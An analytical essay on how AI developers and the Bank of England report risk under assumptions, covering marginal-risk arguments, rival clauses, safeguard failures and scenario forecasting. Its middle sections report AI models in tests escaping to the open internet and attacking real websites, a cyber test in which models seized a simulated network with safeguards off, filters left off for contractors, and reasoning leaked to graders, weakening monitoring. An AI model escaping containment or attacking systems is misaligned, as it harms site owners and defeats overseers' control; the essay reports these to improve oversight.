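Marginal risk is the risk that a model adds to what already exists, so its size depends on what the developer counts as existing. Anthropic's *Threat intelligence report* (2026) compares the harm criminals do with AI to the harm they would do without it, and calls the difference uplift. Anthropic's safety policy uses "marginal risk analysis" for a comparison with the risks "unavoidably posed by other AI systems". A model can add a lot of risk compared with a world without AI but almost none compared with a world in which a rival sells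 something similar.

Marginal risk is the right measure for deciding whether to release a model. Suppose the yearly chance of a serious attack is 2.0% with the models already available, and would rise to 2.1% if a company released another. Withholding the model would prevent 0.1 percentage points of risk, not 2.1, and might also deprive defenders of a useful tool. The Congressional Budget Office measures a bill's cost against a baseline for the same reason.

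Models that anyone can download strengthen the argument. In its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, AISI found that they were 6 to 10 months behind the best models in 2025 and that the gap had since narrowed. Once a downloadable model has a dangerous ability, filters on a company's own product prevent much less harm. Until then, the filters delay that harm. AISI also warned that its result did not predict whether downloadable models would match the latest jumps in cyber ability.

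Anthropic also argues that if one careful developer pauses while others continue, the developers with the weakest protections will set the pace, and the careful one may lose its influence and its ability to do safety research. This argument is serious, but any developer can make it, including one that others would call careless.

### Clauses about rivals

All three companies' frameworks take rivals' actions into account. In April 2025 OpenAI said it might adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It promised first to confirm that the risks had changed, to announce the adjustment, to check that the adjustment didn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and to keep its own safeguards more protective. Google DeepMind wrote that its adoption of its own framework might depend on whether other organisations adopted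 similar protocols.

Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy, published in 2023, committed the company to pause if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of ability, according to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. In February 2026 the company replaced this commitment with plans it expects to carry out whatever other companies do, and recommendations for the whole industry that it does not promise to follow alone. An Anthropic employee argues in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that earlier versions had always allowed the company to drop key commitments if rivals didn't make similar ones, though it had been easy to think they were binding. As with the Australian interest-rate guidance, people remembered the commitments better than the condition attached to them.

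Under its current policy, Anthropic promises to delay in two situations. If it has a clear lead in developing a highly capable model, it will wait until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. If all its competitors at that level can make such an argument, it will wait until it matches them. It makes no such promise if a careless rival is close behind, when commercial pressure would be strongest, although it says it would "strongly consider" a pause in other cases.

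The policy does make the marginal argument harder to use quietly. If that argument plays a major role in a decision to go ahead, both the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which elects most of the board, must approve the risk report. Anthropic must also describe how its models and safeguards compare with competitors' and what it has done to encourage regulation. The company also promises to say when a model poses significant absolute risk, even if the model adds little to the risk that already exists.

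### A baseline that rises with each release

Suppose that without AI the yearly chance of some catastrophe is 0.1%. Three developers each release four models a year, and every release raises the current risk by 10%. Each developer compares the risk with its new model to the risk just before the release and accepts increases up to 15%.

| Release | Risk before | Risk after | Increase over the previous release | Increase over the world without AI |
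|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 0.100% | 0.110% | 10% | 10% |
| 6th | 0.161% | 0.177% | 10% | 77% |
| 12th (end of year 1) | 0.285% | 0.314% | 10% | 214% |
| 24th (end of year 2) | 0.895% | 0.985% | 10% | 885% |

Every release passes the test without any developer lying or breaking a rule, yet after two years the risk is almost ten times what it was. A limit on the absolute increase would have revealed the growth in risk earlier, because the 24th release adds nine times as many percentage points as the first.

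The comparison also holds rivals' models fixed, even though each release affects them. In its August report, Anthropic accepts that its work speeds up other developers, since competitors copy its models' outputs, its research spreads and its success attracts investment. If its release leads a rival to launch an equally risky model three months sooner, the marginal estimate should also include those three months of extra risk.

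One solution is to measure from a fixed year. OpenAI's 2025 framework compares the help a model gives to would-be makers of biological weapons with the tools available in 2021. For its threshold on new weapons, Anthropic suggests comparing against a world with only the best AI models of 2023. With these baselines, a rival's latest release doesn't make the next model look safer.

However, a fixed baseline doesn't help if the threshold moves. In May 2026 Anthropic revised its threshold for new biological weapons. The earlier version covered models that could "significantly help" dangerous groups, and the new one covers models that can "functionally substitute" for scarce experts, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. In August the company reported that its models might give such groups significant help but did not meet the new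 threshold. It says the change tracks the real danger better, which may be true. But readers who saw only that the threshold had not been crossed would not have known that the company had changed it less than three months earlier.

### A test with the safeguards off

Some test conditions make a model look more dangerous than the product people can buy. In December 2026, AISI reported in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* that the two OpenAI models had taken over its hardest simulated company network without help in every completed run. The network was hardened and had no deliberately planted way in. GPT-6.2 Astra's median cost was $168. But the models' safeguards were off, nobody was defending the network, and a setup error had given the models extra access at the start.

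The result is strong evidence of Astra's ability. In August, OpenAI wrote in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that Astra had reached "Critical", the top level in its framework. It confirmed the rating in September, and AISI says its test supports the rating. The comparison with earlier models is also informative because GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded, but it is fair only if Sol had the same starting access.

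The test does not show that a customer could do the same. The customer would have to get past the safeguards, and a real company may have staff and software monitoring for intruders. Suppose, with invented figures, that 1% of attackers get past the safeguards and that the model then successfully attacks 30% of defended networks. An attack would succeed 0.3% of the time instead of nearly always. Among 1,000 attackers, about three would still succeed, and possibly many more if attackers share a method that works.

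The test also doesn't set an upper limit on the danger, because a more determined attacker could spend far more than $168, and the extra access resembles what a dishonest employee already has. The test is most useful for estimating how large the risk would be if the safeguards failed, an estimate that reports on deployed models usually leave out. It shows how much depends on the safeguards, but not how likely they are to fail.

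### Conditions that failed

Anthropic's February 2026 rating assumed that filters were blocking requests for help with biological weapons, but from May 2025 to April 2026 the filters did not run on the platforms that contractors use to rate and test the company's models. The Next Web reports that about 50,000 people had access and produced some 133 million exchanges. The setting that turned off the filters also turned off the logging that might have revealed the failure.

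Anthropic later had one of its models search all the contractors' messages, and the model flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk. Of these, 757 came from the company's own teams and 378 from safety tests. Staff read the remaining 62 and found no clearly concerning misuse, though a few conversations had potentially dangerous uses.

The company was right to go back and raise its February rating of the chemical and biological risk from "very low" to "low", even though it had found no harm. It wrote that the discovery made "other, similar issues unknown to us" more likely. In the invented example at the start of this section, raising the chance that the safeguards fail from 2% to 10% doubles the overall risk, from about 0.014% to 0.029%, with no change in the model or its users.

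The assumption about users failed too. In spring 2026, a few contractors exploited a flaw to access models outside their assigned work. They had access to Mythos Preview without the biological filters for about two weeks. Anthropic learned of the flaw from an outside tip and closed it the same day.

Developers also assumed that models being tested stayed inside their test systems. In 2026, some Anthropic models reached the open internet and attacked real websites. Members of Congress complained in a letter to the company that the earliest incident, in April, had gone unnoticed for about three months. Anthropic began checking its records on July 23, two days after OpenAI disclosed a similar failure. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* reports that a later search of 481 million transcripts brought the total to four cases, all in tests built by the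 same outside partner.

Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reports that Anthropic cited recent cybersecurity incidents when it raised its misalignment rating to "low". The August report formally covers the period to July 15, before the company had started its search, so applying the cut-off strictly would have excluded the incidents. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* says that the company also paused higher-risk training for several weeks and extended its monitoring.

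Developers check a model's written reasoning for evidence of bad intentions, which works best if they never reward or punish the model for what it writes there. Anthropic found that this reasoning had been exposed to the grading system in about 5% of Mythos Preview's training episodes. It had believed it had removed almost all such leaks.

Most of these examples come from Anthropic because it has disclosed the most, not necessarily because it has made the most mistakes. The Next Web notes that no rival has published anything comparable about its own safeguards. A developer that has never reported a failed condition may have better safeguards, or it may not have checked whether its conditions held.

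## Ways of reporting assumptions so that they are not mistaken for predictions

Admitting that an assumption did not hold helps readers of a developer's next risk report, but not those who relied on the last one. To show readers in advance how much a forecast depends on its assumptions, forecasters have proposed putting a warning beside the headline figure, giving their own best guess, publishing alternative scenarios, attaching probabilities to those scenarios, finalizing their assumptions later, and reviewing their errors every year.

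The Bank of England has tried or debated all of these methods since 2024. It stopped publishing a central forecast in April 2026 but had brought one back by July.

### What Bernanke recommended

In his 2024 review, Bernanke wanted the Bank's rate-setting committee to discuss alternative scenarios in every forecast round. Some would compare interest rate decisions, and others would show the effect of a surprise such as higher energy prices. Scenarios could also test what would happen if the committee had misunderstood the economy, or help explain past forecast errors. The Bank would publish the scenarios that best explained its latest decision and would not have to repeat them in the next report.

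Bernanke wanted the committee to put less emphasis on the central forecast, because it rests on assumptions that members may not share. He also recommended a shorter policy statement with fewer numbers and an end to fan charts, which he thought had weak foundations and attracted little public attention. But he advised the Bank to fix its software and models first, because they made alternative scenarios hard to produce.

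Aikman and Barwell collected 28 responses by academics, financial economists and former members of the committee in *The Bernanke Review*. Many contributors gave scenarios qualified support, but they disagreed more about fan charts. Kate Barker thought the charts had probably outlived their time, while Michael Grady called their removal a retrograde step. Charles Goodhart objected that the number of possible scenarios is huge, so choosing among them is even more arbitrary than drawing a fan.

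Goodhart is right that the choice of scenario is arbitrary, but a scenario at least includes the cause of the risk. Readers can't tell from a fan chart that is wider at the top whether the committee is worried about oil or wages.

Aikman's own objection, which is harder to answer, is that it is unclear how to hold a committee to account for scenarios without probabilities, since none of them is a claim about what will happen. With a fan chart, anyone can check over many years whether inflation fell inside the fan as often as the Bank said it would. Ben Nabarro added that a range of scenarios could make it easier for committee members to "duck" difficult questions of strategy.

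The contributors also disagreed about whether the committee should publish its own best guess for interest rates, a step Bernanke had stopped short of recommending. Laura Coroneo and Jagjit Chadha favoured it. Adrian Pagan warned that people would assume rates would follow the published path, as people in Australia had.

### Three scenarios and no central forecast

The Bank adopted part of this programme in November 2025. Pepperstone's *November 2025 BoE Review* (2025), a broker's note, describes a new format with a central projection and a set of risks and scenarios around it. The Bank's forecasts had previously represented the committee's "best collective judgement", but now a majority of members need only agree that the central projection is a "reasonable baseline".

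The war in the Middle East interrupted the new format after two reports. In the April edition of the Bank of England's *Monetary Policy Report* (2026), staff set out three scenarios and designated none as central. The scenarios differ mainly in energy prices and in "second-round effects", which arise when higher prices lead workers to seek higher wages and companies to raise prices further.

| | Scenario A | Scenario B | Scenario C |
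|---|---|---|---|
| Oil price: peak, then mid-2029 | $108, $72 | $108, $81 | $130, $92 |
| Second-round effects | None | Modest | Strong |
| Household spending | Falls by more than usual | Follows past patterns | Follows past patterns |
| Peak inflation | 3.6% | 3.7% | 6.2% |
| Inflation in mid-2027 | 2.9% | 3.2% | 5.6% |
| Inflation in mid-2029 | 1.7% | 2.0% | 2.6% |
| Growth in the year to mid-2027 | 0.8% | 0.8% | 0.5% |

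The Bank of England published no probabilities for its three scenarios, but all nine committee members gave their views on them in the minutes (*Monetary Policy Summary, April 2026*, 2026). Andrew Bailey, the Governor, put most weight on Scenario B and some on Scenario C. Sarah Breeden and Clare Lombardelli also favoured B. Dave Ramsden gave A and B equal weight, Alan Taylor leaned towards A, and Swati Dhingra was not strongly attached to any of the three.

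The remaining members expected more inflation. Megan Greene thought it might end up between scenarios B and C, Catherine Mann expected stronger second-round effects than the scenarios assumed, and Huw Pill saw upward risks in all of them. A single forecast would not have shown most of this disagreement.

### Did readers rebuild a baseline?

Some press reports treated one of the Bank of England's scenarios as its forecast, but they chose different ones. Khaleej Times' *Bank of England holds rates, warns of inflation threat from Iran war* presented Scenario B as the outcome Governor Andrew Bailey thought most likely, which is a fair reading of the minutes. City AM's *Bank of England signals interest rate hikes ahead despite April hold* took a figure from Scenario C and wrote that the Bank's "updated forecasts" suggested inflation above 6%, even though it had just described the scenario's oil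 price assumption.

*Bank of England sounds warning of interest rate hikes ahead* (Kelso, 2026) opened with the same worst case but then told readers that the numbers were not a forecast. Reuters (2026) summarised each scenario in turn.

The Bank had kept a near-term baseline. In *Monetary Policy Press Conference*, Bailey (2026) said the Bank now projected inflation of a little over 3.5% by the end of the year. That figure fits scenarios A and B but not C, so an attentive reader could infer that the Bank thought C less likely.

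Traders did not treat the worst case as a forecast. According to Peel Hunt's *Bank of England scenarios from the April Monetary Policy Report* (2026), they cut the number of rate rises they expected by the end of the year from 3 to 2.6. They would probably have expected more rises if they had believed inflation was heading for 6.2%. However, they were also reacting to the committee's vote and Bailey's remarks.

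A few articles and one day of trading suggest that when an institution withholds a central case, journalists supply one, usually from the middle scenario or the most alarming one. This evidence can't show what the public believed.

### The oil estimates that did not match

The April scenarios also drew a more technical criticism from the Financial Times. Traders Union's *Bank of England oil shock forecasts face credibility questions*, a summary of the newspaper's article, reports that the scenarios were inconsistent with the Bank's earlier estimates of how oil prices affect the economy.

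In its August 2025 *Monetary Policy Report*, the Bank of England estimates that a temporary 10% rise in oil prices adds about 0.5 percentage points to inflation at its peak. The rise also lowers GDP by about 0.1% in one of the Bank's main models, and a second, purely statistical method gives a much larger fall.

Oil cost about $64 a barrel before the Bank's February 2026 forecast, which projected that inflation would fall to about 2%. Scenario B's peak of $108 is 69% higher. If each 10% rise in the oil price adds 0.5 percentage points to inflation, that would add 3.4 points and take inflation to about 5.4%, but the Bank's figure was 3.7%. The same calculation for Scenario C gives 7.2%, while the Bank published 6.2%. Multiplying an estimate for a 10% rise by seven or ten is crude, but the criticism that the inflation figures don't match is correct.

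The criticism about growth is weaker. It is that Scenario C has much more expensive oil than B but almost the same growth. By the main model's estimate, C should lower GDP by about 0.3% more than B, which matches the difference in the published growth rates. The oil prices and growth rates conflict only if the statistical method is right. Growth is the same in A and B because the Bank assumed that households would cut spending more in A, which offsets the benefit of cheaper energy.

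The August 2025 estimate and the April scenarios probably differ because the estimate was too high, not because the scenarios were too low. Motor fuel makes up 2.8% of the basket used to measure inflation, so a 10% rise in pump prices directly adds less than 0.3 percentage points. ECB staff put the effect of a 10% rise in both oil and gas prices at about 0.3 points. According to Traders Union, the Bank's estimates were three to four times as large as those of other major central banks.

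The Bank may therefore have had good reason to abandon its old estimate, but according to Traders Union, it did not explain the change. Readers need such estimates to correct a forecast when its assumptions fail, and anyone still using the August figure in April would have made the wrong correction.

### The central projection returns

By July oil had fallen to $78 a barrel, and the Bank of England returned to a central projection with a milder and an adverse scenario beside it. The Bank warned in its July *Monetary Policy Report* (2026) that the three together did not "reflect the full distribution of risks". Its Monetary Policy Committee judged that inflation was more likely to be above the central projection than below it. According to the *Monetary Policy Summary and Minutes July 2026* (2026), most members thought the range of likely energy prices had probably narrowed since April.

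Energy prices then rose sharply. Oil averaged $108 a barrel in the weeks before the November edition of the Bank of England's *Monetary Policy Report* (2026), and gas futures were about 65% higher than in July. The Bank raised its central projection for inflation at the end of 2027 from July's 2.1% to 4.0%. In its two new scenarios, inflation was 3.6% if demand weakens and 5.5% if energy prices rise further, both well above the July projection.

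In July the committee was right about the direction of the risk, but its wording did not indicate the size. The April scenarios have held up better. The November projection puts inflation at around 5% in mid-2027, closer to Scenario C's 5.6% than to Scenario B's 3.2%. Greene's guess that inflation would be between the two looks right so far, though the actual figure won't be known until next summer.

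The Bank has not followed Bernanke's advice to abolish fan charts. It still bases their width on past errors, but the committee no longer skews them to show the direction of risks. If the committee thinks inflation is more likely to be above the central path than below it, it must now say so in words or publish a scenario.

The ECB changed less than the Bank did. In its June 2025 strategy assessment, it said its decisions would take account of risks and uncertainty as well as the most likely path for inflation, and it named scenarios and sensitivity analysis as tools for this. Its June 2026 projections accordingly kept a baseline but added a severe scenario and the table of energy price paths described earlier. The table is more useful than a scenario to a reader who disagrees with only one assumption. But the ECB, like the Bank, gave no probabilities for its scenarios, so its readers face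 the same difficulty.

### Warnings, cut-off dates and error reports

A warning is easy to add, but the evidence that it works is poor. The central banks of Australia and Canada repeated their conditions many times during the pandemic, but people remembered the dates rather than the conditions. A condition is more likely to stay with a number if both are in the same sentence. The Bank of England's November report includes the condition in some chart headings, one of which begins "Conditioned on the market curve for interest rates". The heading above the main inflation chart, which journalists are most likely to copy, omits it.

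Later cut-off dates make assumptions less out of date, but they don't stop readers from mistaking them for predictions. In April, Bank staff averaged market prices over the 15 working days to April 22, so these prices were on average 18 days old when the report came out on April 30. Bailey told reporters that since the cut-off, oil had risen by more than 20% and the market path for interest rates had moved up by as much as 0.35 percentage points.

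A later date would have included this rise. But Bailey recalled that energy prices had fallen by a similar amount in a single day in early April, after a ceasefire. A forecast based on one day's prices would swing with such news. Staff and the committee also need time to work on the figures.

Publishing an estimate of how much each assumption affects the forecast is an easier remedy, because readers can then update the forecast themselves. But the institution has to explain any change to the estimate.

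Regular error reports are slow and take staff time, but they have the best evidence, because the Bank's report has already changed its forecasts. The Bank's January 2026 evaluation found that other countries' export prices had stayed high for longer than expected after the 2022 energy shock. Three months later, staff built that persistence into Scenario C.

An institution could use such a report to excuse its forecast errors. In *Central reservations*, Taylor explains forecast errors by pointing to energy prices and other global factors, and adds that other central banks have reached similar findings. This explanation is accurate but incomplete, because wrong assumptions about energy account for only about half of the Bank's largest error.

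### Why forecasters avoid probabilities

Without probabilities, even a candid statement such as "I put most weight on Scenario B" can be too vague to use. Suppose two committee members truthfully say this, each putting just over half the weight on B. If one puts the rest on A and the other puts it on C, the first expects inflation of about 3.05% in mid-2027 and the second expects about 4.4%.

Forecasters often object that probabilities for scenarios would be spurious. In one sense they are right, because Scenario A is an exact path for oil prices, and the chance that prices will follow it exactly is practically zero. A probability makes sense only for a range, such as oil averaging less than $85 over the next year. The scenario then illustrates what would happen if prices were in that range.

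The ranges must also cover every possibility, which the April scenarios did not. Even in Scenario A, the mildest, oil did not fall below $80 until early 2027, but the actual price was below $80 by July.

The committee has to judge the odds of a war ending when it sets an interest rate, even though nobody knows them. If it keeps the rate low, it is betting that Scenario C won't happen. Publishing a rough probability, such as "between 10% and 25%", doesn't require more knowledge than that decision does, so uncertainty about the odds isn't a reason to withhold one.

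Committees also fear that publishing a probability will commit them to it. Events in 2026 suggest that this risk is small. In April, Ramsden did not completely rule out Scenario C. In June, the Miami Herald quoted him as placing "even less weight than before" on it. Members revised their views in public, and the committee was still free to hold its rate in July and raise it in November. Such a commitment would be a bigger problem for the IMF, which would have to publish the odds that one of its member governments will break a promise.

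Critics also say that publishing too many scenarios confuses people. Pepperstone's *April 2026 BoE Review* (2026) complained that inflation might peak anywhere between 3.6% and 6.2%, depending on which scenario the reader preferred, and argued that such wide ranges made the growth and unemployment figures nearly worthless. But the width was justified, since the Bank's own central projection later moved by almost two points in three months. The complaint is really about the lack of even rough probabilities, which readers would need to combine the three scenarios into one expected figure.

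### A worked entry for an AI risk report

AI developers could use the same remedies. Their risk reports already list many conditions but rarely give the chance that each will hold. The model and all the figures in the entry below are invented.

If three assumptions hold, there is a 0.02% chance that criminals use the model to cause more than $1 billion of damage over the next 12 months.

| Assumption | Authors' probability that it holds | Risk if only this one fails | Event that forces a revision |
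|---|---|---|---|
| Filters run wherever the model is available | 95% | 500 in 100,000 | Any platform runs without filters for more than a day |
| Tests found the model's full abilities | 90% | 100 in 100,000 | An outsider gets the model to do a dangerous task that it failed in testing |
| Nobody steals the model | 98% | 1,000 in 100,000 | Signs of unauthorised access to the model's files |

If two or more assumptions fail, the estimated risk is 3,000 in 100,000. If failures are independent, the chance that all three assumptions hold is 0.95 × 0.90 × 0.98, or 83.79%. The chance that only the filters fail is 0.05 × 0.90 × 0.98, or 4.41%. The probabilities in the other rows are calculated the same way. Each case's contribution to the total risk is its probability multiplied by the risk in that case.

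| What happens | Probability | Risk per 100,000 | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three hold | 83.79% | 20 | 16.76 |
| Only the filters fail | 4.41% | 500 | 22.05 |
| Only the tests were wrong | 9.31% | 100 | 9.31 |
| Only theft occurs | 1.71% | 1,000 | 17.10 |
| Two or more fail | 0.78% | 3,000 | 23.40 |
| **Combined** | **100%** | | **88.62** |

The authors' best guess is therefore about 89 in 100,000, more than four times the figure in the claim. Over a quarter of it comes from cases in which at least two assumptions fail, although such cases have less than a 1% chance of occurring.

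If the company discovers that one platform ran without filters for a month, and lowers its probability that the filters will hold from 95% to 80%, the combined risk rises to about 200 in 100,000. The figure in the original claim would still be 20 in 100,000, because it applies only if the filters work.

The independence assumption also needs checking, because a careless company might run both its filters and its tests badly. If the chance of both failing is 2% instead of 0.5%, while each remains as likely to fail as before, the combined risk is about 124 in 100,000 instead of 89.

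A company that leaves out the probabilities of its assumptions is still making a guess, since readers will then treat every assumption as certain. Its 95% for the filters may be little more than a guess, but if the true figure is anywhere from 90% to 99%, the combined risk lies between 126 and 59 in 100,000. Even the lower end of this wide range is almost three times the figure in the claim.

The objection about security is stronger. An attacker could use a low probability to identify the weakest safeguard, and could use a description of how a safeguard fails to defeat it. A company could publish only the combined figure, with a range, and give the breakdown to an outside auditor or a government institute. The public could not then correct an assumption it disagreed with, but it would at least have the best guess. Commercial secrecy is a weaker excuse for withholding the breakdown, because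 the probability that filters keep running reveals little about how a company builds its models.

Companies will still be tempted to choose flattering probabilities, because a high risk figure could frighten customers and help people who sue. But the entry is easier to check than a bare estimate of catastrophe. Anyone with access to the logs can see whether the filters stayed on, while nobody can check a risk of 89 in 100,000 against one company's record. Suppose a company makes 20 predictions of this kind and gives each a 95% chance of holding. If the probabilities are right, about one should fail, and if the failures are also independent, the chance of four or more failing is less than 2%. An auditor who found four failures would therefore have good reason to distrust the company's next estimate.
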